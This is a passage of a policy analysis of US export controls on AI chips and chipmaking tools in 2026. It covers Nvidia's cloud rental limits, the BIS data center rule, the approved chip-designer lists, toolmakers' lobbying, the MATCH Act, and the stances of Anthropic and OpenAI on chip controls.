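Nvidia started restricting rentals before the government did. In early November 2026 it told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from customers outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nscale would not have met this requirement in 2025. One cloud company said of the rule, "It will definitely hurt business."

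Nvidia's limit was much looser than the government's for any sizable company. If revenue is roughly proportional to chips, a cloud company with 100,000 H200s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's quota. Under the November rule, it needs a license to rent them more than about 760. Nvidia may have wanted to protect itself while prosecutors looked into Megaspeed, or it may have hoped that acting first would prevent a stricter rule, which came within days anyway.

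After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). The warning shifts some of the compliance burden to the cloud companies. Large ones have lawyers to trace who owns each customer, but a small one may turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers it could lawfully serve.

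The companies can still try to change the rule, because BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggested that its clients focus their comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. A higher threshold would help every operator with Chinese customers, while a narrower definition of linked data centers would mostly help large cloud companies, which have the most sites to link.

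### The argument over what the law already required

BIS called the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is reasonable as policy. If a Chinese company needs a license to own a chip in Singapore, letting it rent the same chip without one defeats much of the purpose of the license requirement.

The rule is harder to defend as an account of past law. Morrison Foerster wrote that it contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Wiley went further and concluded from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that, before November 2026, the controls did not bar data centers from giving Chinese companies remote access.

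A great deal of money may depend on who is right. Companies that built the earlier projects in good faith could owe penalties if those projects already needed licenses. Otherwise, they face only the new deadline. BIS seems to have worded that deadline cautiously, since it threatened future restrictions instead of treating the existing service as a violation. Still, losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips could hurt a cloud company more than a fine would.

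The history also shows the risk of relying on BIS's interpretations. Cloud companies could point to an opinion that BIS had held for 17 years, but officials changed the result without a public comment period. Companies with good contacts in Washington may have seen the change coming, while a young foreign cloud company with one large Chinese tenant was less likely to be warned and had much more to lose.

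### Malaysia's response

Of the five host countries that have responded publicly in detail, Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS released the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centers that serve third parties. His government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had an official explanation.

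Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not extend them to Chinese or other investors. He had raised the matter with Trump in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar said the condition required American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule instead restricts the supply of advanced chips to buyers in Malaysia, so he may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks.

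Malaysia's consent matters less than Anwar's remarks might suggest, because the rule applies to suppliers, who need a license to ship to a Chinese or Malaysian buyer whatever the Malaysian government thinks. Malaysia could welcome Chinese data centers, but it can't promise them Nvidia chips. Malaysian developers could construct buildings for American cloud companies. Malaysia would then keep some of the investment, but the Americans would get the more profitable cloud business.

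Washington needs Malaysia's help with enforcement because BIS has few inspectors abroad. BIS has also threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Johari said his officials were struggling because they had no proper records of who received the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the importers' names. Much of that information is in license files and exporters' reports, which are generally confidential under U.S. law.

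## Do lists of approved chip designers keep newcomers out?

The lists give established designers an advantage, though they don't bar newcomers. In January 2025 BIS named 33 designers, most of them large companies, whose statements about a chip's performance foundries could accept. Unlisted American startups have had to accept extra reporting, and from 2027 they will have to apply to BIS to keep the same treatment. Startups in places such as Singapore face more difficulty because in November 2026 officials closed two routes that small designers had relied on. The listed companies don't appear to have asked for the list.

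### How a foundry can make a restricted chip without knowing it

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to Sophgo after discovering the match. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 and issued new rules for foundries the same week.

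A foundry prints the pattern that its customer supplies and may not know how fast the finished chip will run. BIS wrote that some contracts prohibit foundries from analyzing a customer's design files, and that the files can be hard to interpret. A customer can also have another company do the packaging, which joins one or more dies and their memory into a finished chip. Two modest dies can become one restricted chip after they leave the foundry.

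In October 2023, BIS had tried to help foundries by publishing a warning sign: they were supposed to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits, so a dishonest customer could order a restricted chip with just under 50 billion. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, foundries have had substantial trouble detecting customers who misstated their chips' performance.

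### The presumption and the ways around it

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, and is meant for data centers. "Advanced" covers any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors, so the presumption also applies to phone processors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* stresses the presumption of data center use because it removes the entry's exclusion for slower chips sold for other uses.

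A foundry can overcome the presumption if someone BIS trusts vouches for the chip:

| Who vouches | What they must state |
| --- | --- |
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it falls outside 3A090.a |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | The transistor count and, for the higher limits, that the chip has no high-bandwidth memory |
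| One of 24 approved packaging companies | The same as the foundry |

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes that even a listed designer must supply a datasheet or a similar statement. That statement is sufficient because the designer is on the list.

For the other two routes, the finished chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Only for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for those shipped in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter.

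Transistor counts are easier to check than performance but only roughly indicate it. Apple's M3 Pro, a laptop processor, has 37 billion transistors. Apple is on the list, so its foundry doesn't need to rely on the count. A startup whose laptop processor had as many transistors would have to qualify another way.

### Who got on the first list

The list included well-known AI chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. It also included defense contractors such as Raytheon and L3Harris, foreign companies such as Sony and MediaTek, and Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin mining chips. Cerebras was the only young company on the list that specialized in AI chips. Groq, SambaNova, Tenstorrent and d-Matrix were not on it.

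BIS and the other agencies considered each company's compliance record, its ownership and its ability to prevent misuse of computing power. They also looked at the volume of its chip trade and whether it had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips. These are sensible grounds for trusting a company, but a new designer can't have a long history of compliance or of buying chips.

The first companies also seem to have been listed without applying. BIS described how the agencies chose them and said it would contact them afterward to make sure they kept complying. Every other company must submit a request with details of its ownership and recordkeeping, and accept a possible site visit. The committee that approves validated end-users for data centers also decides these requests, so any one of four departments can block a designer. A company with a Chinese parent isn't eligible. A refusal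 doesn't create a new license requirement, and the company can apply again.

The committee's 30-day limit also applies here, but decisions have probably taken longer. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) gave unlisted designers until December 31, instead of April 13, to have an application on file, partly because the agency wanted more time to process requests. BIS estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more requests for opinions and 20 more approved designers.

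The January 2025 rule gave some companies another advantage. If BIS had privately told a company that it needed a license for certain chips, and then exempted one of them during the previous year, that chip generally stayed exempt under the new rule. This didn't help designers that had never negotiated such an exemption. BIS didn't name the companies that benefited.

### What an unlisted designer must accept

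BIS softened the effect on newcomers by creating a second status, the authorized designer. Until the end of 2026, any designer headquartered in Taiwan, the United States or most allied countries can have this status without applying, as long as it has no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Israel and Singapore, which both have chip startups, are not among the eligible countries.

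An authorized designer must give its foundry information for a quarterly report to BIS. The report names the designer and a contact person, and lists the product names and quantities of any chips that fall under 3A090.a or that the foundry must presume fall under it. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about whether the customer is a real business, whether it appears on a government blacklist, and whether anyone in the deal seems to be overpaying. If an answer raises a concern, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

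BIS made foundries responsible for the reporting because only a few can make such chips, while they have many customers. That keeps a startup's paperwork fairly light. But a small order creates compliance work for a foundry that an order from Nvidia doesn't, and a foundry with full production lines can choose its customers.

### One chip from two companies

Suppose a company designs a data center chip for running small AI models. The chip has no high-bandwidth memory, and its TPP of 1,500 is low enough to fall outside 3A090. The die measures 300 square millimeters, and the foundry's process fits 130 million transistors per square millimeter, so the chip has an estimated 39 billion.

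| Date | Designer on the approved list | Unlisted American startup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | Sends the foundry a datasheet | Sends a datasheet and agrees to quarterly reports |
| First half of 2027 | The same | The same, if it has applied to join the list |
| After 180 days without approval | The same | Loses authorized status, and 39 billion transistors is over the 2027 limit of 35 billion |
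| 2029 | The same | The foundry or an approved packager can vouch for the chip, because the limit is 40 billion |

A startup that applies on December 31, 2026, would lose its authorized status 180 days later, on June 29, 2027, if BIS hadn't approved it by then. Making an advanced wafer commonly takes three months or more, so the startup could complete one production run in that time but perhaps not a second. It can't control how long the committee takes.

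The treatment of companies founded later is also a little unclear. In its summary of the April 2026 rule, BIS says it must receive applications by December 31. But the amendment only changes the date in the earlier text, which let designers apply after the cutoff and use the 180 days. If BIS treats December 31 as a firm deadline, a startup founded in 2028 would have no temporary status.

How much losing approved status harms a chip designer depends on where its chips are going. The January 2025 rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so a foundry that couldn't overcome the presumption might have needed a license even to send a chip to a packager in the same city. That requirement is gone, so an American startup that has its chips made and packaged in Taiwan and delivered to California seems to need no license for those steps, even without approved status. The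 presumption also binds only foundries and packaging companies, so once the startup has the chips, it can sell them under their true classification.

So the list matters much less for American startups than it did when BIS wrote it. It could still hurt them if a foundry or packager ships directly to a customer in a country that requires a license, or if a cautious foundry prefers listed customers. Enforcement is also in some doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a House member's call to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' checks of their customers, which appears to be this one.

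### Why the designer's location now matters

Under the November 2026 rule, certain designers can no longer rely on statements from the foundry and packager, so their only remaining route is approved or authorized status. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that the change covers designers located in Singapore, the four other countries that the same rule singled out, or three of BIS's country groups of concern. It also covers designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

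Advanced AI chips need a license in these countries, so the presumption has a practical effect there. A Singapore startup might design a security camera processor with a 50-square-millimeter die made on the same process. The chip would have 6.5 billion transistors, about a fifth of the limit. Before November 19, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the count and ship it to Singapore without a license. Now TSMC must treat it as a data center AI chip unless BIS approves the designer. An American startup with the same chip can still rely on TSMC's statement.

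The startup can apply for approval, but BIS said in 2025 that the application is for designers that plan to make chips covered by 3A090.a. It isn't clear how a company that makes only camera chips would qualify. A designer with a Chinese parent can't qualify, so a foundry apparently needs a license to send it even a phone processor made on these processes.

Officials worried that a Chinese company could set up a front in Southeast Asia, order chips with transistor counts just under the limit and use them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change gave the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use foundries elsewhere. The concern is reasonable, because officials can't tell from a transistor count who owns the customer. But the rule applies equally to chips with 6.5 billion and 29 billion transistors, even though the smaller chip is much less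 useful for AI.

The change could also hurt some established companies. 이 reports that small designers without approved status had been the main users of the two closed routes, and that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung. Samsung's foundry could lose customers. The article appeared two days before the rule took effect, so it describes a fear of lost orders, not actual losses.

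### What the industry asked BIS to change

SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association on the Interim Final Rule* (2025) didn't ask BIS to scrap the lists. It asked for exemptions, and several would help small designers at least as much as large ones:

- **Small chips.** The presumption would not apply to chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. This would have spared the Singapore camera chip.
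- **Shared prototype runs.** Several designers often put their chips on one wafer to split the cost, and each gets a few hundred dies. SIA wanted BIS to exempt these runs, or at least those of up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer.
- **Test chips.** Foundries could send out chips that they make only to check their own processes, and get them back packaged, without overcoming the presumption.
- **Dummy transistors.** Foundries add these to keep a die's surface even during manufacturing. They do no computing, so SIA wanted BIS to leave them out of the count.

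The prototype exemption would probably help startups most, since they may need several attempts before they have anything to sell. The security risk looks small. Even if all 600 dies had the computing power of an H100, they would total about 9.5 million TPP, less than the 12 million that a foreign data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a license. BIS would need to stop customers from ordering one batch after another, but it could do that with a yearly cap.

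SIA also pointed out a problem for packaging companies. If the designer had no approved or authorized status, the foundry needed the packager's statement about the finished chip before shipping the wafer. The finished chip didn't exist yet, so the packager could only vouch for a plan. BIS's April 2026 amendment changed only the date and addressed none of these requests.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked that wholly owned subsidiaries of approved American companies count as approved wherever they were located. It argued that foreign packagers would otherwise take the business, with no gain for security. That may be right for subsidiaries under close control, but the change would have widened listed companies' advantage over startups, which have no approved parent.

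### Did the listed companies want the list?

The evidence suggests that approved designers benefited from the list without asking for it. BIS wrote that commenters on its earlier rules had commonly asked how to confirm that a chip was under the limits. Clear instructions would be most useful to foundries, which risked penalties if a customer lied. BIS could have answered the commenters with transistor limits alone, but the agencies added a list of trusted designers. Nothing in BIS's explanation indicates that a designer proposed the list. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council then wrote the November restrictions, which took business from foundries and packagers that BIS had approved.

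The list still raises rivals' costs, as Salop and Scheffman's argument would predict, because Nvidia only has to send a datasheet, while a startup must also report, apply and wait. There is a good security reason to treat them differently at first, since a large designer with years of licenses has far more to lose by lying to TSMC than a company that was unknown a year ago. That reason weakens once the startup has handed over its ownership records and passed the questionnaire. Most of the remaining disadvantage then comes from how long BIS takes to decide, and the agency could remove it by letting authorized status last until it decides.

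## How did equipment makers affect the controls on chipmaking tools?

The Dutch and Japanese governments won exemptions for their chip toolmakers from the broadest U.S. rules, while American toolmakers remained bound by them. The American companies complained that the difference in rules hurt them without stopping China, and Congress is now close to restricting their foreign rivals too. Lobbying may also have helped keep one large Chinese memory maker off the Entity List.

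### Five suppliers in three countries

Five companies account for an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a study published in October 2025:

- **Applied Materials** (United States) sells tools for most steps of chipmaking except lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light.
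- **Lam Research** (United States) makes machines that etch patterns into a wafer, deposit thin layers of material on it and clean it.
- **KLA** (United States) specializes in inspection and measurement.
- **ASML** (Netherlands) has about 83 percent of the lithography market and leads in the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips.
- **Tokyo Electron** (Japan) makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals.

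A control on one country's companies can move sales to another's. If Washington stops Lam from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, the factory can try to buy one from Tokyo Electron. Lithography is different because no American company competes with ASML's main products. A Dutch limit on ASML therefore gives American companies no lithography sales, and it may reduce their sales of other tools if the Chinese factory can't expand.

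All five have a lot at stake. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, and 36 percent of revenue at both ASML and Applied Materials.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted tool exports without other countries joining it. BIS also barred Americans without a license from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, so American engineers had to stop servicing machines there. Lam told investors the rules would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

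American officials reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch rule followed in September. The Dutch rule covered ASML's newer immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, starting with the NXT:2000i. The Netherlands already kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China.

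ASML may have influenced which chipmaking tools the Dutch government restricted. In March 2023, before the government published the rule, the company said it took "most advanced" to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, and the final rule matched that reading. But officials may have already told ASML what they intended.

The limit did not cover an older machine, the NXT:1980i, which can also make 7-nanometer chips, though probably less efficiently. Washington required a license for it only for sales to certain advanced factories, such as those of SMIC, China's largest foundry. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China, while orders for two of the restricted models fell to zero. China bought 26 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024. Like Nvidia's H20, the 1980i fell just below a limit,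 and an established company could sell it in large numbers.

### The exemption for 33 countries

By 2024 American officials were considering using the foreign direct product rule to control tools made abroad. The rule could reach almost any machine from ASML or Tokyo Electron, because the machines contain chips made with American technology. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had told officials the existing policy was hurting American companies without stopping China's progress.

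The two allied governments didn't want Washington to decide what their companies could sell. Japan also had to consider Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported that Toyota had privately warned officials in Tokyo that China might cut off critical minerals.

BIS applied the rule to foreign-made tools in December 2024 but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both had adopted their own nationwide controls on the most advanced tools after American diplomacy, but they did not match American limits on supplying and servicing particular Chinese factories.

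The exemption depended on where a company made a tool, and South Korea, Malaysia and Israel weren't on the list of exempt countries. A machine that an American company built in Malaysia could need an American license when a competing machine built in Japan did not. Officials trying to protect American toolmakers probably wouldn't have designed the exemption this way. It makes more sense as a concession to keep two allies cooperating.

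### Which Chinese factories to list

Many tools can make both advanced and ordinary chips. American rules let companies sell these tools to most of China without a license but require one for sales to factories on the Entity List. Which factories are on the list therefore matters as much as the technical limits.

BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, but under lenient terms. It presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, and it reviewed applications for machines that could also make older chips case by case. From 2021 through 2024, two toolmakers filed 262 license applications for SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were still pending or had been returned. The committee thought the approvals were very likely not for advanced tools, which would be consistent with BIS's policy. Even so, the approvals show that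 toolmakers could still do substantial business with a listed chipmaker.

In December 2024 BIS added about 140 names to the Entity List. They included SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three chipmakers with ties to Huawei that were among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. BIS left out CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, which is also used in high-bandwidth memory. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT.

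This is probably the best evidence that American toolmakers lobbied successfully. Shortly before the release, Bloomberg reported that officials had dropped some stricter measures, including a listing for CXMT, after months of talks with allies and intense lobbying by American companies. But Japan also had sales to protect, and BIS already restricted American supplies to any Chinese factory making advanced memory. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons led officials to drop the measures.

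### What the House committee found

In November 2024, the House Select Committee on China opened an inquiry into all five companies with its *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024). Three months later, in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025), the committee publicly criticized Lam for failing to disclose information about its China sales. In its final report, though, the committee said all five had cooperated and didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law.

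Chinese customers paid the five companies $38 billion in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. That was 39 percent of the companies' revenue, up from about 25 percent in 2022. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the Chinese sales.

The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List or on the Pentagon's or Treasury's lists of Chinese military companies, plus their known affiliates. The 2022 figures below are calculated from the changes it reported.

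| Sales to companies already restricted at the time | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam | About $1.8 billion | $786 million |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

The American companies' share of these sales fell from more than half to about 16 percent. Much of that drop isn't business they lost to a rival, because ASML, which mostly sells lithography equipment, accounted for $2.98 billion of the 2024 total. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is more worrying for them, since it competes directly with all three.

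American companies also sold a great deal to factories that BIS had not listed yet. The committee found that 2024 sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 made up 20 percent of revenue at two of the American toolmakers and nearly the same share, 19 percent, at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined.

Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that were unrestricted at the time of sale but restricted by February 2025 rose by far more. The committee suspected that Lam had shifted business to substitutes for the listed factories, but Lam may simply have been selling to whichever factories were expanding. Either way, a list that officials update every year or two delays sales more than it prevents them.

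### What a "level playing field" would require

The American companies' complaint can support two opposite policies. Washington could loosen its own rules to match the Dutch and Japanese ones, or make the allies tighten theirs. Either would help American toolmakers compete with Tokyo Electron, but only the first would let them sell more to China.

The committee wanted the second. It argued that toolmakers from all allied countries should share the short-term pain equally. It had shown each company summaries of its findings and had used their feedback "where appropriate", so the toolmakers had access. But several of its nine recommendations would cost the American companies dearly:

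| Recommendation | Likely effect on American toolmakers |
| --- | --- |
| Bring allied controls into line with American ones | Removes an advantage of foreign rivals |
| Ban far more tools from all of China, including those for 300-millimeter wafers | Ends much of their China business |
| Apply a presumption of denial to listed factories, including for allied tools | Hurts Tokyo Electron and ASML more |
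| Cover affiliates of listed factories and track tools | Adds costs and loses some sales |
| Bar factories that use American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones | Protects them from new competitors |
| Restrict components that Chinese toolmakers need | Slows those competitors |

The other three recommendations were more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and support for training and recruitment in the industry.

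The proposed ban on Chinese tools in factories that use allied ones comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler described. Almost every modern factory uses tools from at least one of the five companies, so the ban would shut Chinese toolmakers out of most of the world. The committee also wanted tariffs on Chinese equipment, with allied equipment exempt. It cited national security as its reason, and there is no public evidence that a toolmaker asked for these measures.

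The committee doubted that losing China would hurt the companies for long. It quoted Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". Rick Wallace of KLA had made a similar point about customers who moved their investment. Those comments are hard to reconcile with warnings of catastrophic harm. But both executives assumed that demand would move to factories outside China, which may not happen if Chinese factories switch to Chinese tools.

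### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Foreign chipmakers with factories in China got special treatment from the start. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. Without permission to import American tools, these companies could not have kept their more advanced production lines running for long.

BIS gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year authorizations in October 2022. A year later it made the two Korean companies validated end-users for chipmaking tools, with no expiry date, and TSMC later got the same status. South Korea's presidential office announced the decision on the Korean companies, which suggests that talks between governments played a large part in the arrangement. The status also helped the American toolmakers that supplied the companies' factories.

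In August 2025 BIS revoked the Korean companies' status from the end of that year, and TSMC soon disclosed that it would lose its own. BIS said that American-owned factories had no such privilege. It planned to grant licenses for operating the existing factories but not for expanding or upgrading them, and it expected about 1,000 more license applications a year. The companies then obtained annual approvals for 2026, so they did not have to seek permission for every shipment. They need new approvals for 2027.

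The approvals favor established chipmakers over Chinese newcomers such as YMTC, a flash memory maker that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2022. Favoring established chipmakers in this way was part of the policy's purpose. But Samsung and its suppliers have much less security than they did under the permanent status, because BIS can now change the terms every year.

### The affiliates rule

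In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which a listed firm owns at least a 50 percent stake. The restrictions also apply to any company in which one of those subsidiaries owns at least 50 percent.

The rule would have covered many subsidiaries but not sister companies. The Huawei supplier Pengxinwei, which BIS listed in December 2022, has the same state-owned parent as SwaySure and Pengxinxu. Because Pengxinwei doesn't own the other two, its listing would not have covered them. BIS listed them separately two years later.

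Applied Materials told investors the rule would cost it about $600 million in revenue in fiscal 2026. The rule was also likely to widen the gap with Japanese and Dutch rivals, which generally didn't need American licenses to supply the same factories.

BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, after Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in which China eased its controls on rare earths. American toolmakers got their sales back, but the truce explains the suspension better than their lobbying does. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connected the extension to the truce. The rule will come back into force after that date unless BIS acts again.

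### The bill to bring allies into line

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would extend American limits on chipmaking equipment to companies in allied countries. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version on April 2, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Sponsors from both parties have adopted the level playing field argument. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the current arrangement "puts American companies last".

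A U.S. House draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) also declared that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied technology or components. That policy would help all five incumbents against their newest competitors.

The bill's main targets are ASML and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. American toolmakers hardly compete with these companies, so security explains that part of the bill better than a wish to win business for Applied Materials or Lam. Commercial protection is a more plausible motive where the bill covers Tokyo Electron.

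The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk because it would stop the company from selling or servicing machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June. Ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, warned that the bill would place a disproportionate burden on European companies.

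Opposition hasn't stopped the MATCH Act so far. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defense bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego then said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, and the Dutch trade minister arranged talks in Washington, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the negotiated defense bill, released late on December 8, includes the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of December 9, both chambers still had to vote on the defense bill.

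If the MATCH Act passes, toolmakers will have less to gain from lobbying BIS. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to write export controls of this kind into law, which would make them much harder for an administration to change.

### Did the established toolmakers gain or lose?

American toolmakers lost ground to Tokyo Electron and ASML among restricted customers, but the controls didn't push them out of China. Tokyo Electron's China revenue in 2024 was about $5.8 billion, judging by the committee's figures, and ASML's was about $11 billion. The three American companies made up the remaining $21 billion, roughly, of the five companies' $38 billion. ASML's China sales grew by about $8 billion from 2022 to 2024, around half of the five companies' total increase.

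Some of that growth was probably early buying by factories that expected tighter rules, so the toolmakers may get fewer orders later. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen from 36 percent to about 20 percent.

Chinese toolmakers have gained share more steadily. They supplied 6 percent of their home market in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023, while their world share rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. The controls can't explain all of this, because Beijing set out in 2015 to replace foreign tools. The committee argued that more controls wouldn't speed up the effort, since China was already spending about as much on it as its companies could absorb. But a new toolmaker also needs factories willing to try its machines, and a factory that can't buy from Lam has more reason to try a Chinese one.

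So the established companies lost share in China even as their sales there grew. Continued sales may only delay further losses, because some of their best customers are helping to replace them. SwaySure and Pengxinxu have the same state-owned parent as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that recently raised $2.8 billion and wants to make equipment for nearly every step of chip production. The committee expects SiCarrier to learn from the American, Dutch and Japanese machines already in the two chipmakers' factories.

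## What do frontier AI developers ask for, and who benefits?

Anthropic has consistently asked for tighter chip controls, while OpenAI has supported them intermittently. Both companies gain when controls slow their Chinese competitors. But officials rejected several of their main requests in 2025 and early 2026, and no public evidence shows that a developer caused the rules it later benefited from. The companies' campaign against rivals that train on their models' outputs may protect them more directly than chip controls do, even from American startups.

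### What Anthropic wants

Anthropic defended the AI Diffusion Rule in *Securing America's compute advantage* (April 2025), after Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule. Anthropic wanted countries in the rule's middle group that had secure data centers to get more chips through agreements with Washington. It also wanted BIS to lower the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s, because smugglers could make several purchases just under it, and asked for more enforcement funding.

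Anthropic's position has changed little since. In January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called H200 sales to China "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urged officials to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. In July, Amodei wrote that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment at all.

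### How OpenAI's position changed

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025). It wanted to keep the three groups of countries but sort them differently:

- **Tier I** would be open to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a low risk of passing chips on. They would face no caps.
- **Tier II** would contain only countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach China or its allies.
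- **Tier III** would be China and a few countries aligned with it.

Under this plan, a country such as India or Poland could have left the middle group by making the commitment and guarding its chips. The approach, which OpenAI described as a "commercial growth lens", would have given the company more customers and more places to build. Some of the suggested security terms would also have protected it from competitors. They included keeping Huawei chips out of data centers in Tier I countries, along with Chinese models that OpenAI considered a privacy or security risk.

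OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2025 that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right goal, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In June, after BIS had abandoned its country tiers, OpenAI still favored sorting countries by their commitment to democratic AI (Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group*, 2025). Later that year, Altman questioned whether export controls alone could reliably hold China back, Tom's Hardware reported.

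Stan's *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls on chips for China, according to congressional aides and lobbyists who spoke to Politico. Less than four weeks later, Seyfferth's *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was backing an effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. The public record doesn't explain the change.

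OpenAI may have stayed silent because it depends on Nvidia for chips and has taken its money. But Amodei denounced the H200 sales two months after Nvidia agreed, in November 2025, to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

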